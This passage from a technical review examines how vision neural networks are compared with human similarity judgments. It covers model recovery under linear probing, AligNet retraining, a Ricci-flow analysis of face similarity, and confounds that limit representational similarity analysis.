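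They first fitted 20 varied vision networks to 4.5 million THINGS judgments. The table shows how often four of the networks predicted the human choice as W became more flexible. The last column gives the whitened Pearson correlation between each network's squared distances before and after fitting a full W.

| Network | Zero-shot | One weight per unit | W with 30 columns | Full W | Correlation of distances |
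|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.4% | 59.6% | 0.83 |
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 0.79 |
| DINOv2 Large | 41.3% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 56.5% | 0.46 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9% | 39.9% | 51.2% | 50.7% | 0.38 |
| Average of all 20 | 43.2% | 49.4% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 0.56 |

Fitting raised the average accuracy by 12 percentage points and considerably changed most of the networks' geometries. It also made the networks harder to tell apart by accuracy, as the gap between the most and least accurate networks fell from 17 points to 9. CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained to match pictures with captions, and ViT-L/16, which was trained to label pictures, were nearly tied after fitting. A W with 30 columns was about as accurate as a full W, so the extra flexibility brought little benefit here.

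For the simulations, the researchers adjusted the temperature of each fitted network until its choices were as variable as people's. Each network then took a turn as the generator, making one simulated choice on each of a random sample of triplets that were not in the THINGS data. The researchers went back to the original representations of all 20 networks, including the generator, and fitted a new W for each to the simulated choices. They then used the refitted networks to predict choices for held-out images. Recovery succeeded if the generator's predictions were the most accurate. The 20 generators and 30 random samples of triplets gave 600 tests for each amount of data, and guessing would succeed in 5% of them.

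With a few thousand training triplets, recovery succeeded less than 20% of the time. The success rate was below 50% with 100,000 triplets, which is typical of a small experiment, and below 80% with 4.2 million. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, most of them trained on images and text, the rate levelled off near 70%.

The analysis also often misidentified the type of network. The winner among the 30 networks had the same kind of training objective as the generator (learning from labels, from images alone or from images with text) in 73.7% of tests with the most data. It had the right type of architecture, out of only two, in 70.3% of tests. A researcher who used the winner to argue that human vision depends on language, for example, could easily be wrong.

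### Why another network can win

A network that generates simulated choices can be worse at predicting them than another network. The generator made the choices with a W fitted to millions of human judgments, but it has to learn a suitable W again from noisy simulated data, and the penalty in the fit keeps it close to its original geometry. Another network whose original geometry is closer to the target may need less fitting and make better predictions.

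The mistakes fit this explanation. The analysis often wrongly identified CLIP ResNet-50 as the network that had generated the data, and CLIP ResNet-50's geometry changed least when fitted to human choices. Networks that rivals often outperformed on data they had generated themselves, such as Inception-ResNet-v2, changed much more. In a regression by Avitan and Golan, the generator's margin over a rival was larger if the rival's geometry had changed a lot when fitted to human choices (standardised coefficient 0.495), and smaller if the generator's own geometry had (−0.23).

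The other significant predictor was the effective dimensionality of the generator's fitted representation, which measures how many directions its variation is spread over:

effective dimensionality = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

In this formula, λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component, one of a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the patterns vary along them. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the result is 10. If two directions have variances of 9 and 1, it is 1.2. After fitting, the value was 16 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 218 for EfficientNet B7, another network that often lost on its own data. Generators with higher values had smaller advantages (−0.455), perhaps because there are more directions to learn from the same noisy choices. This finding is less secure than the one about shifts, because it was no longer significant when the researchers used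 a different measure of dimensionality, while the shifts still were.

Differences in the number of features are not the main cause of poor recovery. Networks with more units have more adjustable numbers in W, which could help them fit human choices better, but recovery did not improve when every network was reduced to its first 500 principal components, giving each a W of the same size. Each W still had 250,000 adjustable numbers, however, so fitting could still move a network far from its original geometry.

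### Accuracy against identification

The less flexible W was, the easier it was to identify the network that had generated the choices, but the less accurately the networks predicted human choices. Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with a 30-column W, a diagonal W, and no fitting at all, each time using the same restriction to generate choices and to predict them.

Some of the advantage of zero-shot evaluation is built into this test. Without fitting, the generating network predicts its choices from the same similarities that produced them, so it can lose only by chance. A person's similarities will not exactly match those of any unmodified network. Good recovery in the zero-shot simulations therefore shows that the data can distinguish the candidates, but not that the winning candidate resembles people.

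Avitan and Golan acknowledge that the same problem affects the whole method. Their simulations always included the true model among the candidates, but a real experiment does not. Passing a recovery test is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable comparison. The percentages also depend on which networks are compared, and the simulations covered only one behavioural task. Brain recordings give many continuous measurements per image instead of one choice per triplet, so the trade-off could be milder or more severe with that kind of data.

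Avitan and Golan recommend running such simulations before interpreting a comparison, and testing items on which the candidates disagree. They also suggest restricting the transformation, for example by requiring the fitted values to be non-negative so that features can't cancel each other out. Another option is to change the networks so that they need less fitting.

### Retraining the network

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) used human judgments to change the networks' own weights. Training directly on the THINGS choices worked badly, because the networks overfitted to the small set of images and lost some of their earlier abilities. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports preliminary experiments in which even a linear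 transformation involved a trade-off between matching people and performing well on other tasks.

The researchers therefore used a "teacher" network to build a larger data set, called AligNet. To make the teacher, they froze the weights of SigLIP-So400m, a network trained on images and text, and fitted a linear transformation and a constant shift to human choice probabilities estimated by VICE. This raised the network's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. They then used the teacher to compute choice probabilities for ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

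As a control, they trained the same students with the original teacher, before it had learned from human choices. The table compares the results for two students, ViT-B, which had learned to label images, and DINOv2, which had learned from images without labels. The first row shows accuracy, and the others show Spearman correlations with human similarity matrices.

| Human data | ViT-B: original | ViT-B: control | ViT-B: AligNet | DINOv2: original | DINOv2: control | DINOv2: AligNet |
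|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS choices | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| On-screen arrangements of 118 images | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Ratings across categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Ratings within categories | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The control shows that ViT-B improved partly by copying a stronger network. But the human data added a great deal when people compared objects from different categories, even in tasks outside the training. They added little for comparisons within a category, such as fruits or furniture, probably because THINGS choices mostly involve broad distinctions.

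The researchers also collected new choices, called Levels, from 473 people. On triplets of objects from three different categories, the student networks' accuracy rose from 35–57% to 66–69%. A single person agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time. The networks' score measures agreement with the majority of five answers, which is easier to predict than one person's answer, so scoring higher doesn't make them more humanlike than people. The networks were also less certain on triplets that took people longer to answer, and for triplets from three categories, the correlation between uncertainty and response time rose from at most 0.18 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

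AligNet improved performance on other tasks too. When a classifier had only one labelled example of each class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and data set. It also rose consistently on tests where the training and test images came from different subgroups, such as different breeds of dog. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points. Some networks trained on images and text became slightly less accurate on corrupted images and artistic renditions.

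Human judgments account for only a small part of the improvement in learning from one example, since students of the unaligned teacher improved almost as much. Students of the aligned teacher had a small but statistically significant advantage, doing better in 80 of 110 comparisons.

### What changed inside the retrained networks

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured the networks' internal distances as well as their choices. After training, images from the same everyday category, such as dogs, were closer together relative to other pairs, and images from different broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, were farther apart. In the original ViT-B, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar textures or backgrounds, but after training they were close to other animals. The changes were larger in later layers.

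A change in geometry was to be expected, because the students learned choice probabilities rather than single choices. Their geometries also became much more alike, but the students had all learned from the same teacher, so this similarity is not independent evidence that they converged on a human geometry.

The human data were only judgments and response times. In one test, the researchers selected the 200 pairs of images on which ViT-B's aligned and control versions disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the two images in each pair were in meaning. The ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the aligned network's similarities and −0.12 with the control's. This is good evidence that the aligned network's distances predict human judgments of unfamiliar images. The study did not test whether those distances match the distances between patterns of brain activity.

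A network that predicts human choices well can still be much worse than another network at classifying photographs. The researchers trained a network with random initial weights on AligNet alone, and it predicted THINGS choices almost as well as the students that had learned other visual tasks first. But its accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs from one example per class was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. The two networks therefore differed greatly in what they represented about the photographs, or at least in how easily a simple classifier could use it.

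Retraining also removes differences that a researcher might want to study. Before AligNet, the students' correlations with the on-screen arrangements ranged from 0.04 to 0.49. Afterwards, they were all between 0.74 and 0.75. This is a good result for someone who wants a network with human-like similarities, but the final scores give almost no information about which original network was most like a person.

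The students also learned an average of many people's judgments. Chong and colleagues tested an alternative with their models of individual people's brain responses. They fine-tuned each model on the judgments of the person whose brain it modelled, which gave the best overall match to human judgments and reproduced which participants judged alike. Fine-tuning on judgments pooled from many people also improved the match but did not reproduce that pattern.

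## A face-similarity study in which choices match and geometry does not

In linear probing, a network's predicted choices follow directly from the similarities between its transformed representations. If a network has a separate trained readout, its choices can improve without its geometry improving to the same extent. Torbati, Gaebler and colleagues (2025) describe what they take to be such a case in *Geometry matters*. Two versions of a network fitted to human judgments of faces predicted people's choices about equally well, but the distances inside one resembled the human similarities much less than those inside the other.

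### Still and rotating faces

The judgments came from an earlier experiment by Hofmann, Ciston and colleagues (2024), *Dynamic presentation in 3D modulates face similarity judgments*, in which people did an odd-one-out task with computer-generated faces. In the 2D condition, people saw still images of the faces from the front. In the 3D condition, the heads rotated continuously. The researchers made the 50 female and 50 male faces by reconstructing 3D head models from portrait photographs.

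A set of 100 faces gives 161,700 triplets, and the researchers collected answers to all of them in both conditions. Because each pair of faces appeared with each of the other 98 faces, researchers can calculate similarities by counting, without a model such as SPoSE.

The reported size of the experiment varies. Hofmann and colleagues report 2,605 participants in their abstract, while Torbati and colleagues report 2,710. The second figure matches a results notebook in *FaceSim* (Hofmann, 2024), in which 1,397 people completed the 2D condition and 1,313 completed the 3D condition. The notebook lists 194,261 answers for 2D and 185,473 for 3D. Torbati and colleagues give 194,261 as the total number of answers, but that figure covers only the 2D condition. The results below use the notebook's counts.

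Rotation changed people's judgments very little on average. The similarity matrices from the two conditions had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. Single answers were much less consistent. An answer from one condition predicted the answer to the same triplet in the other only 48% of the time. People agreed with one another slightly more when the faces rotated. Hofmann and colleagues fitted models to the choices to find which facial features mattered. The distance from chin to cheek, the size of the eyes and the shape of the nose were most important in both conditions, but the ratio of a face's width to its height and the length of the upper face mattered more in 3D.

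People did not simply sort the faces by gender. About three quarters of the triplets contained both female and male faces. If people had always rejected the face whose gender differed from the other two in these triplets and guessed in the rest, a model could have predicted 83.8% of their choices. The noise ceiling was only 66.3% in 2D and 68.7% in 3D.

### A network with its own decision block

The network was an adaptation of VGG-Face, which other researchers had trained to recognise faces. It has three parts:

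- The original VGG-Face, up to a late layer, turns each image into 4,096 numbers. Its weights stayed fixed.
- A new layer turns the 4,096 numbers into 300. It has about 1.2 million adjustable weights.
- A decision block receives the 300 numbers for each of the three faces, arranged in pairs. It passes them through four convolutional layers, which slide small sets of learned weights along the numbers, with nonlinear steps in between. The result is three scores, and the face with the highest score is the odd one out.

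The researchers trained the new layer and the decision block together on 70% of the choices, used 15% to monitor training, and kept 15% for testing. They trained one version on the 2D choices and the other on the 3D choices. The 3D choices were judgments of rotating heads, but VGG-Face takes still images, so the 3D version's input did not include the rotation.

| | 2D | 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting choices | 57.0% | 57.8% |
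| Noise ceiling | 66.3% | 68.7% |
| Corrected score | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The corrected score shows how far the network got from guessing to the noise ceiling:

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/3) / (ceiling − 1/3)

The 3D-fitted network was slightly more accurate than the 2D-fitted one, but its corrected score was lower because people's choices were also more predictable in the 3D condition. VICE, a model designed for such choices that doesn't use the images, reached 59.3% in both conditions, and the network came close to that.

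### From distances to a graph of neighbours

Torbati and colleagues wanted a measure of distance that reflects how each face relates to its nearest neighbours. Straight-line distance can be misleading if the points representing the faces lie on a curved surface. On a rolled-up sheet of paper, for example, two points on adjacent turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the paper.

To measure distance along such a surface, Torbati and colleagues converted each set of representations into a graph in which each node is a face. They linked each face to its nearest neighbours, roughly 5 to 10 depending on how densely the surrounding faces were packed. For the network's graph, they found the neighbours from its vectors of activity, and for the human graph, from the similarity matrix inferred from people's choices. They chose the lower limit of 5 because it was the smallest value that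 kept every graph in one piece.

All links start with a length of 1, so the rest of the calculation depends only on which faces are linked, not on the exact distances between them in the original data.

### Curvature on a small graph

The next step is to measure how well connected the area around each link is. The mathematician Yann Ollivier proposed a suitable measure in 2007, now called Ollivier–Ricci curvature. For two linked nodes x and y, it is

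κ(x, y) = 1 − W(mₓ, m_y) / d(x, y)

Here d is the length of the shortest path between the nodes. The term mₓ describes one unit of material, such as sand, spread over the area around x, and m_y does the same for y. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to rearrange the first distribution into the second, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it moves.

Suppose six faces form two triangles, A–B–C and D–E–F, joined by a link between C and D. Each face's sand is spread evenly over its neighbours. For the link A–B, A's sand is half on B and half on C, and B's is half on A and half on C. The halves on C already match, so only the half on B has to move to A, a distance of 1. The work is 0.5 and the curvature is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

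For the link C–D, C's sand is divided equally among A, B and D, and D's among C, E and F. The plan that takes the least work moves a third of the sand from A to C and a third from D to F, each over a distance of 1, and the last third from B to E, over a distance of 3. The total work is 5/3, so the curvature is −0.67.

| Links | Curvature | Length before | Length after one step of Ricci flow |
|---|---|---|---|
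| A–B, E–F | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A–C, B–C, D–E, D–F | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| C–D | −0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |

Curvature is positive inside the tightly connected groups and negative on the link between them.

### Ricci flow and the flow distance

Ricci flow uses these curvatures to change the lengths of the links. Richard Hamilton introduced it for smooth shapes in 1982, and Ni and colleagues adapted it to graphs in 2019. At each step, every link gets a new length:

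new length = d(x, y) − κ(x, y) · d(x, y)

Links with positive curvature shrink and links with negative curvature stretch, as in the last column of the table. The program then recalculates the curvatures and repeats the process, for 30 steps in this study.

The flow distance between two faces is the length of the shortest path between them in the final graph. In the example, A is at first three times as far from F as from B, and after one step it is six times as far. The flow therefore exaggerates clusters, which makes it good for detecting whether faces form groups. But a modest change in which faces are linked could also change the distances a lot.

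Torbati and colleagues put the flow distances for all 4,950 pairs of faces into an RDM and calculated the Pearson correlation between the human and network RDMs. This last step is ordinary RSA with a different distance measure, although they present the method as an alternative to usual RSA practice.

### The missing cluster of female faces

In the 2D condition, the fitted network's flow distances correlated with people's at 0.63. In both RDMs, faces of the same sex were close together, and female and male faces were farther apart. In the 3D condition, the correlation was only 0.33. The human RDM still had the two groups, but the network's no longer separated them clearly.

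The female faces accounted for much of the change. For each face, Torbati and colleagues correlated its distances to all the others in the human data with the same distances in the network. In 2D, these correlations were high for most faces. In 3D, they were still fairly high for the male faces but lower for the female faces. The researchers also used Ricci flow to divide each graph into communities, groups of faces with many links among themselves. Communities of female faces appeared in the 2D-fitted network but were not coherent in the 3D-fitted one.

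The curvatures differed in a similar way. Two overlapping bell curves best described the distribution of curvature across the human graph. They were centred on 0.18 and −0.08 in 2D and on 0.19 and −0.10 in 3D. The distribution for the 2D-fitted network also had two, at 0.21 and −0.08. The distribution for the 3D-fitted network had only one, at 0.07, as did that for the original VGG-Face, at 0.01.

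Torbati and colleagues conclude that "high task performance does not guarantee a human-like internal organization". They say the match was weaker in 3D because the network was built for still images and could not learn the richer geometry of 3D perception.

### Whether the network returned to its original geometry

According to Torbati and colleagues, the 3D-fitted network was closer to the original VGG-Face than to people. They tested this with two measures. One is the Wasserstein distance again, this time between the curvature distributions of two graphs. The other, the heat diffusion distance, compares how heat would spread through the graphs:

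distance = ‖exp(−tL₁) − exp(−tL₂)‖²

L₁ and L₂ are the graphs' Laplacian matrices, which describe how their nodes are linked, and t is how long the heat spreads. For every possible starting face, the formula compares where the heat ends up in the two graphs, then adds up the squared differences. In a test with artificial data, this distance was smaller between a simple shape and a compressed version of itself than between two different shapes.

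The table gives averages over 100 random subsets of 70 faces. Smaller numbers mean greater similarity.

| Comparison | Curvature, 2D | Curvature, 3D | Heat, 2D | Heat, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and fitted network | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1.60 | 1.69 |
| People and original VGG-Face | 0.12 | 0.13 | 2.05 | 2.08 |
| Fitted network and original VGG-Face | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.98 | 1.79 |

These numbers don't support the claim. The 3D-fitted network was equally far from people and from the original network by curvature, and closer to people by heat diffusion. It stayed closer to the original than the 2D-fitted network did, but it lay between the original and people.

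The communities give a similarly mixed picture:

| | People, 3D | 3D-fitted network | Original VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of communities | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Share of possible links present within communities | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Modularity (concentration of links within communities) | 31.5 | 21.6 | 11.8 |
| Conductance (links between communities relative to links within) | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
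| Average embeddedness (overlap between neighbourhoods) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The fitted network was closer to people than the original network was in the number and density of its communities, and its modularity was almost exactly halfway between the two. The original network was slightly closer to people in conductance, but the differences were tiny, and embeddedness hardly differed among the three graphs.

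Some evidence favours the researchers' reading. The 3D-fitted network had one bell curve where people had two. When Torbati and colleagues linked each face to more neighbours, the two networks became slightly more alike, and people remained separate from both. But these results fit a partial loss of human-like structure better than a return to the original geometry.

### Whether ordinary distances missed the change

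Torbati and colleagues also argue that standard measures largely missed the weaker match in 3D. The 3D-fitted network's RDM correlated with the human one at 0.54 using Euclidean distance and 0.43 using cosine distance, compared with 0.33 using the flow distance. But the text doesn't give the Euclidean or cosine correlations for 2D, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the standard measures missed anything. A Euclidean correlation of 0.54 in 3D would clearly indicate a weaker match if the 2D value were 0.85, but not if it were 0.57.

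The face-by-face results suggest that the standard measures detected at least part of the change. In 2D, the fitted network matched people well under every distance tested. In 3D, the weaker match for female faces was especially visible with Euclidean distance. The correlations were lower and more scattered both with the flow distance and with plain shortest paths through the graph, computed before any flow. Some of the extra sensitivity may therefore come from reducing the data to a graph of neighbours.

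Hofmann's notebook offers a comparison across both conditions. It gives Spearman correlations between the human similarity matrix and matrices from several stages of the network:

| Stage | 2D | 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-Face, best layer | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fitted network, embedding | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Fitted network, decision stage | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The embedding's correlation fell by 0.06, while the correlation of flow distances fell by 0.30. This supports the claim that conventional RSA is less sensitive to the change. But the two analyses are not fully comparable. Hofmann used rank correlations and may have measured similarity within the network differently, and the 0.72 for the 3D embedding is well above both standard correlations that Torbati and colleagues report.

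A larger fall doesn't necessarily make the flow distance a better measure, because it could be responding strongly to a real difference in geometry or to small errors that change which faces are linked. Torbati and colleagues give no noise ceiling for the flow distance. They could estimate one by splitting the human answers in half, building a graph from each half, and correlating the two sets of flow distances. A score of 0.33 would indicate a serious mismatch if the halves correlated at 0.9, but much of the gap could be noise if they correlated at 0.5. Noisier 3D answers probably don't explain the fall, since people agreed more in that condition.

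### Where the network's agreement with people comes from

The decision stage matched people equally well in both conditions, even though the embedding's match became weaker. It also matched the human similarities among female faces slightly better in 3D (0.80) than in 2D (0.74). This comparison leaves out how far female faces are from male faces, but it shows that the problem with female faces in the network's internal distances did not carry over to its decisions about them.

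The decision block can explain this because it learns its own way of comparing faces. Like the readouts described earlier, it can amplify a distinction that barely affects the distances, such as a difference between female and male faces in a few units whose activity varies little.

The statement that the network "fails" to form a cluster of female faces is therefore ambiguous. The layer may lack the information, or it may contain it in a form that distances don't show. Training a simple classifier to tell female from male faces using the 300 numbers would help distinguish these possibilities. Another test would be to predict people's choices from the distances in the layer, without the decision block. If these predictions were much less accurate for the 3D-fitted network than for the 2D-fitted one, the 3D-fitted network's match to people's choices would depend more on the decision block.

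The comparison with people also mixes two kinds of data. Torbati and colleagues computed the network's distances from its internal activity, but they inferred the human distances from choices. Hofmann compared the network's decision stage with human choices, which are closer to the same kind of data, and the correlation was 0.88 in both conditions. The mismatch in 3D is therefore between a layer of the network and a matrix summarising human behaviour. No brain recordings show whether the faces form the same two groups inside people's visual systems. They may not, since people's judgments of objects contain divisions that are weak in IT cortex.

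### Whether 3D vision is the cause

Torbati and colleagues explain the mismatch in geometry by proposing that human perception of rotating faces has a complex geometry that a network for still images cannot reproduce. But the human similarities were nearly the same for rotating and still faces (correlation 0.93), and the human curvature distributions had almost identical pairs of bell curves. By the study's own measures, the geometry inferred from judgments of rotating faces was hardly more complex than the one for still faces. The 2D-fitted network came fairly close to the still-face geometry, so a network of this design can probably also come close to the rotating-face geometry.

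The two human matrices differ somewhat. Their correlation was lower among female faces (0.84) and among male faces (0.88) than across all the faces, and some facial features mattered more in 3D. Judgments of rotating faces might therefore depend on details that are hard to see from the front. If so, the network would have to find substitutes for these details in a still image, which could change its internal distances. The study doesn't test this.

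Chance in training is another possible cause. Networks that start from different random weights can reach similar accuracy with different internal arrangements, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier. Torbati and colleagues compare only one fitted network per condition. Their random subsets of 70 faces show how much the results depend on the faces analysed, but not how much they would change if the networks were retrained. Training ten networks on each set of choices would show whether the 3D-fitted networks consistently have lower flow correlations.

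The researchers note that they tested only one family of networks and only computer-generated faces. Within those limits, two networks with the same design have nearly equal choice scores, but their internal distances match the human matrix to clearly different degrees. Even if that difference is due to chance in training, it shows that the choice score doesn't determine the layer's geometry. The comparison is weaker evidence about 3D perception, because the 3D-fitted network differs from the other in both its training data and its training run.

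## Matching matrices built from different features

In the face study, two networks predicted people's choices about equally well, although their internal distances matched the human ones to different degrees. Conversely, two systems can have the same distances between items while responding to different properties of them. We can then infer little from their matching RDMs about what either system detects or how it will treat new items.

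### Colour and shape

Suppose one system has a single unit that outputs 1 for red things and 0 for blue things. Another has a single unit that outputs 1 for circles and 0 for squares. A researcher shows both systems a large red circle, a small red circle, a large blue square and a small blue square. Each system outputs 1 for both circles and 0 for both squares, so the two RDMs are identical and correlate at 1.

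The researcher then separates the two properties by showing a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square:

| Pair of items | Colour detector | Shape detector |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 0 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle, blue square | 1 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 1 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 0 | 1 |

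The correlation falls from 1 to −0.5, although neither system has changed. With the first set of items, no distance measure or correction for noise could have distinguished the detectors, because their responses matched on every item. Linear regression could not have distinguished them either, so the problem is not specific to RSA.

With more than two categories, two properties can each identify the category and still produce RDMs that don't match. Suppose four kinds of object have hues of 1, 2, 6 and 7 on some scale and lengths of 1, 6, 2 and 7. Either property identifies all four kinds, but the distances in hue and the distances in length correlate at −0.37. For the RDMs to match, kinds that are close in hue must also be close in length.

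Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call two such properties second-order confounds. In their example, one system detects how surfaces reflect light and another detects overall shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, while dogs and light bulbs differ in both, so the two systems could have very similar RDMs for these objects.

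### Networks that rely on a single pixel

Dujmović and colleagues began their simulations with two mathematical systems that receive points on a plane. In one, the similarity of points x and y depends on the straight-line distance between them. In the other, it depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin:

exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) and xᵀy/(‖x‖‖y‖)

Here σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The researchers drew 50 points around each of two centres. When the centres were (1, 8) and (8, 1), the two groups were far apart and lay in different directions from the origin, and the similarities in the two systems correlated strongly. When the centres were (1, 1) and (8, 8), the groups were still far apart but lay in the same direction, and the correlation was low. Dujmović and colleagues call the false match a mimic effect and its dependence on the data a modulation effect.

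They then created the same effects in VGG-16, a standard image-classification network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured the distances between the ten classes in its last convolutional layer. They added one pixel to each image, in a position that indicated the image's class. A search program chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a Spearman correlation above 0.90 with the network's distances between classes. A second network trained on these images learned to rely on the pixel alone, classifying images almost perfectly with it and close to chance without it. The ordinary network ignored the pixel.

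When the test images included the pixel, the RDMs of the two networks matched about as well as those of two ordinary networks. Other networks, which learned from pixels whose positions were unrelated or negatively related to the class distances, classified just as well but had much lower RSA scores. Dujmović and colleagues take this as evidence against the simpler explanation that all the networks had learned the same representation and differed only in their readouts.

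The researchers repeated the experiment with recordings from monkeys and fMRI data from people:

| Compared with | Cue added to the images | Position of the cue | RSA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16, 10 classes | One pixel | Follows the network's class distances | Near the noise ceiling |
| Monkey IT, 8 categories | Patch of 5 × 5 pixels | Follows the distances in monkey IT | Equal to an ordinary network's |
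| Human IT, 6 categories | One pixel | Follows the category hierarchy | Equal to an ordinary network's |

In the human comparison, the researchers placed the pixels by category, without using the brain data. They put the pixels for animate categories close together and away from those for inanimate ones, and arranged faces and bodies in the same way. Pixels in random positions gave a significantly lower score. The test images were the 92 used in the comparison of humans and monkeys described earlier.

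Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from high RSA scores are likely, not just possible, because properties such as colour and texture probably follow the category hierarchy too. Their human result shows that such a property need not match the brain's distances in any finer detail to produce a high score. But it may also mean that the ordinary network's score was easy to reach. On nearly the same images, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's animate–inanimate classifier had already scored slightly higher than the entire seventh layer of their network.

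The scores also depended mostly on differences between categories. The CIFAR-10 comparison used the five images in each class closest to the class average. The main monkey analysis used only 28 distances, one for each pair of categories, although the results were similar with all 3,200 images.

An RSA score can also stay the same when the overlap in features changes. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) simulated two brain regions and varied how similarly they responded to properties of the stimuli. The correlation between the regions' RDMs stayed flat.

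### Whether better stimuli solve the problem

Defenders of RSA can object that the monkeys and people saw the original photographs, and only the networks received the versions with added cues. When the networks in the monkey experiment received the original photographs, the ones that relied on the patch scored low. An ordinary RSA study shows both systems the same images, so it would have rejected those networks.

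A natural confound would be harder to catch because it would be in the images that both systems see. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations don't show whether such confounds explain any published result. Some evidence suggests that uncontrolled properties matter in real data. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) examined the monkey recordings that Dujmović and colleagues had used. These recordings are part of Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. A good proportion of the networks' predictive success came from the backgrounds of the images instead of the objects. The scores were based on predicting neural responses rather than on RSA, but they could easily mislead someone studying object recognition.

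The obvious remedy is to vary the properties independently, as with the circles and squares. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, Dujmović and colleagues call for more RSA studies that manipulate images this way. But a researcher has to suspect a confound before removing it, and photographs vary in many ways. Using several image sets, or images for which candidate models make different predictions, makes a false match less likely.

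*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a statistical correction that measures how similar the inputs are and uses regression to remove this similarity from both matrices before comparing them. This can help with a confound that the researcher has measured, but it can't separate properties that coincide completely. In the first set of circles and squares, for example, removing the shape distances would also remove the colour distances. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that fully eliminates unknown confounds when researchers compare complex systems using natural images.

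### Visual and semantic dimensions

Another approach is to look for the features behind the similarities. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* by applying the odd-one-out task to VGG-16. They sampled 20 million triplets from 24,102 photographs of the 1,854 THINGS objects. In each triplet, they took the two images with the largest dot product in the network's second-to-last layer as the most similar pair. They then fitted VICE separately to these choices and to 4.7 million human choices.

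The analysis gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The similarity matrices reconstructed from these dimensions had a Pearson correlation of 0.55. When the researchers paired each human dimension with the most similar network dimension, the best pair correlated at 0.80 and the rest progressively less. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the match between the matrices, so the match didn't depend on a few shared features.

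Two raters classified the dimensions without knowing which came from people. Visual dimensions described appearance, such as "round" or "green", and semantic ones meaning or knowledge, such as "food-related". The raters agreed on 82% of the dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest. Most human dimensions were semantic, while the network had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. Four other networks also relied more on visual properties than people did. The difference was smaller for CLIP, which had learned to match images with captions.

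Even dimensions that seemed to correspond could differ. One human dimension was high for animals in general. Its closest match in the network was low for some animals but high for cages and mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals. The network's dimensions had looked coherent when Mahner and colleagues tested them with common interpretability methods, such as generating images that maximise a dimension. They found the differences only by comparing the dimensions directly with human ones.

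The researchers also removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the choice probabilities to see which dimensions mattered most for each choice. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. Semantic dimensions mattered more for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for the network, in both choices and representations.

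These results are weaker evidence about perfectly matching matrices, because a correlation of 0.55 allows for many differences. The human dimensions also come from judgments, which may draw on knowledge that the visual system doesn't represent. Mahner and colleagues note that people might recognise objects using mainly visual properties and still judge similarity by meaning. A method other than VICE could also divide the same similarities into different dimensions, though both sets of dimensions came from the same procedure.

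### How simple features dominate an RDM

Systems can also share one feature and differ in another that barely affects the RDM. *Representation Biases*, by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025), reports that the network described earlier made both its easy and its hard classification perfectly on new data. But the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%.

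The effect on an RDM is easy to calculate. Ignore the rest of the variance, and suppose a large set of items contains all four combinations of the two features equally often. Two items that differ only in the easy feature are then ten times as far apart, in squared distance, as two that differ only in the hard one:

squared distance = 10 × (1 if the easy feature differs) + 1 × (1 if the hard feature differs)

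The resulting RDM correlates at 0.995 with the RDM of a network that computes only the easy feature, and at 0.10 with that of a network that computes only the hard one. From the first correlation, a researcher could reasonably conclude that the two networks work in almost the same way, although one performs a task that the other can't.

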